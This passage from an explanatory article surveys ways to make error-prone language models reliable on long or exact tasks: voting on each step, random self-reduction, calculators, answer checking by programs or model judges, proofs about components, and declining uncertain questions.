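The chance of getting all $s$ steps right is this probability raised to the power $s$. The table shows this calculation for the 20-disk puzzle.

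| Required lead | All moves right, at 99.9% accuracy per call | All moves right, at 99% accuracy per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 35% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of three takes just over three votes per move on average, or about 3.2 million calls for the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would be enough for a 95% chance of success on a task a thousand times as long. Larger steps would cost much more, because a vote counts as right only if everything in it is right.

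The formula assumes errors are independent, and they mostly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 random steps twice, no step was wrong both times. In the full run, the system also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose to about 10% in replies longer than roughly 700 tokens, and discarding such replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

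One move still needed 18 votes before the right answer won. In the sample wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one, and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. A slightly stronger tendency to misread that position could have made the whole run fail.

The result depended heavily on the instructions. The prompt required the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. Each call only had to apply this simple rule, and the model did not have to find the rule or decide what should count as a step. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's summary of the work, describes it as carrying out "a known plan". A short program could follow the same plan with very little computation. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to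 study how reliably language models can carry out long tasks.

They also tried having the model split up the task itself. For multiplication, other calls to the model voted on how to divide each problem. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. These were preliminary experiments on a task that people already know how to divide.

### One step that is usually wrong

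Splitting a task into steps does not help voting correct a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time, requiring one answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%, and one such step is enough to spoil a long task.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of $n$ checkers swap places. They gave the models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. The puzzle takes only 168 moves when $n$ is 12. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved it.

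| Checkers on each side | One call per move | Voting on each move | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. When it failed, it had usually chosen the right move but left out one checker while copying a long row of identical ones. Small transformers have the same difficulty with strings full of repeated symbols.

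One remedy, LEAD, first takes several votes on the next move. If the votes disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on the next move those predictions imply. Changing the starting point can change the model's answer. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right in half its replies when it started at that move, but in all of them when it started two moves earlier.

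With 13 checkers on each side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. LEAD also cannot correct an error if all the first votes agree on it. On the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first votes to 70 to make such unanimous errors less likely. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so combining models might work better here than it did on Colombian law.

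### Turning average accuracy into accuracy on every input

Voting gives the model the same question repeatedly, so it fails when the model always gets that question wrong. For some mathematical functions, called random self-reducible functions, a program can instead give the model random questions and calculate the original answer from its answers to those. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used this property to test and correct unreliable programs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their work.

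Suppose a program multiplies numbers modulo $m$, which means that it gives the remainder after dividing the product by $m$. To multiply $x$ and $y$, pick random numbers $r$ and $s$ from 0 to $m-1$ and use

$$xy = (x-r)(y-s) + r(y-s) + (x-r)s + rs \pmod m.$$

For example, 37 × 48 = 1,776, which is 76 modulo 100. If $r$ is 12 and $s$ is 95, then $x-r$ is 25 and $y-s$ is −47, which is the same as 53 modulo 100. The program now has four other products to find:

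| Product | Answer modulo 100 |
|---|---|
| 25 × 53 | 25 |
| 12 × 53 | 36 |
| 25 × 95 | 75 |
| 12 × 95 | 40 |

The answers add up to 176, which is 76 modulo 100. The program has found 37 × 48 without ever receiving that question.

For any $x$, $x-r$ takes every value from 0 to 99 as $r$ does. Each of the four pairs is therefore equally likely to be any of the 10,000 possible pairs. If the program is wrong on 1% of all pairs, each of the four products has a 1% chance of being wrong, so an attempt fails at most 4% of the time. This limit holds even though the four pairs are not independent.

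This limit is the same for every $x$ and $y$. A program that always gets 37 × 48 wrong can still answer it correctly at least 96% of the time this way, because its chance of failure now depends on its average accuracy rather than on the particular question. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking a majority vote lowers the error rate further. Five attempts bring it to at most 0.06%, and 11 attempts, which take 44 calls, bring it to about 1.6 in a million. Voting works because the random numbers make the attempts independent, even if the program is deterministic.

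The same idea could help with parity, where GPT-5.2 failed on the string 11000. The system picks a random string, such as 01101, and flips the bits of 11000 wherever the random string has a 1, which gives 10101. The model then finds the parity of 01101 and 10101 instead. Both have an odd number of ones, so 11000 has an even number. A model that is right on most five-bit strings could therefore get any one of them right with high probability.

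The method works only if the program's average accuracy is high enough. For multiplication, it is guaranteed to succeed if the program is wrong on less than an eighth of all pairs. The method also needs a separate, reliable program to combine the answers, and combining them has to be easier than the original task. Addition has a similar formula, but it is of little use because combining the answers takes another addition.

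The method can replace an unusual question that a model gets wrong with random, more typical ones, but it does not help if the model gets those wrong too. For example, finding the exact product of any two two-digit numbers requires $m$ to be more than 9,801, so most of the random factors have four digits. Language models are usually less accurate on such numbers.

Most tasks have no known formula of this kind. The approach works for certain classes of functions, according to the MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*. In *Learning Randomized Reductions*, Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) built software to search for new formulas. It found them for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, and for 64 when language models suggested what to try. Word problems and customers' refund requests have no obvious equivalent. A similar method is to reword a question and vote over the answers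 to the different versions, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest as a way to make errors more independent. But the reworded questions are not a random sample of all questions, so high average accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy on them.

### Calculators and code

If a task has a known algorithm, a program can carry it out without the model's errors. The model still has to call the program, give it the right input and report the result correctly. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, notes that a model may do a small multiplication itself because the problem looks too easy to need a calculator. In a long task, it may also skip the calculator to write less text or make fewer calls.

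Suppose a model calls a calculator for 95% of sums and the result is right 99.9% of the time when it does. If it gets 90% of the other sums right, its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.999 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 99.4\%.$$

Most of the remaining errors come from sums the model does without the calculator. These figures are invented, and Sato argues the point without measuring how often models fail to call a tool. A developer can prevent these errors by having the software send every sum to the calculator, but this works only for sums the software can recognise.

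A calculator cannot correct a wrong interpretation of the question. When o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from Oliver's total, its arithmetic was right, and a calculator would also have given 185. Even when Llama-3.1-8B wrote programs and a computer did the arithmetic, it still did worse on variants of GSM8K problems than on the originals.

### Checking the answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A model that gives 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 can also supply the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. A program then checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The equation shows that any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer cannot pass this check, however the model found it.

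A system with an exact check can retry until an answer passes, so its accuracy after $k$ attempts is the model's pass@k. The hypothetical fixed model would still fail on a tenth of tasks, but the system would report that it had no answer instead of giving a wrong one. This does not help with parity, because checking an answer takes as much work as finding it.

When no exact check exists, developers often ask another language model to judge the answer, but that model also makes mistakes. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 92% of proofs written by Gemini models but only 81% of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's. Judges can also give different verdicts on the same proof. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), two open models were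 less likely to reach a unanimous verdict as the number of repeated judgements rose from one to seven.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers with 99% accuracy, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8,910 | 990 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 90 |

The answers the judge accepts are 99.9% accurate, but 92% of those it rejects are also correct, so someone has to review 1,080 rejected answers to find 90 errors. The judge helps less if it tends to miss the same errors that the model makes.

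Another option is to prove that part of the system is always right, so nobody needs to check each answer. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) does this for small trained components that are attached to language models and answer yes-or-no questions about chains of family relations. All 23 components that learned the task were proved correct for chains of any length, under stated conditions. The proof check also rejected a component that had passed 3,000 random tests. That component found the right answer if it ran until it finished, but the language model read its output earlier, when it was still wrong on chains of four or more statements.

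These proofs assume that the component receives the right input. Developers still have to measure whether the language model reads the text correctly, much as they would if the model were using a calculator.

### Declining to answer

A system can also pass a question to a person when it is unsure, although it is difficult to determine when it should. Pan and colleagues argue that handing over a question should count as reliable behaviour when the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported.

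One rule is to return an answer only when three runs agree. On questions with two possible answers, the erratic model with 90% accuracy would then answer 73% of the time, and 0.14% of those answers would be wrong. The fixed model gives the same answer on every run, so it would answer every question and be wrong 10% of the time.

Real models show the same weakness. Althoubi summarises work by Tan and colleagues (2025), who took 15 samples per question and tested how well disagreement between samples identified wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 for errors that were the same every time. Althoubi also describes data collected by Ding (2026), in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because it comes from students'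 separate runs and nobody recorded the exact model versions.

A model's own probabilities are an unreliable guide to which answers need review. In Althoubi's tests of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. A developer who set a confidence threshold in one mode and then switched to the other could send the better answers for review and release the worse ones.

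Where tests have already found a limit, the system can use that limit instead of the model's confidence to decide when to decline. The length-limited model from the first example could decline every sum of more than 20 digits and would then never give a wrong answer. The carry-blind model could decline sums with long carry chains, which a few lines of code can detect, although the same code could do the addition just as easily.
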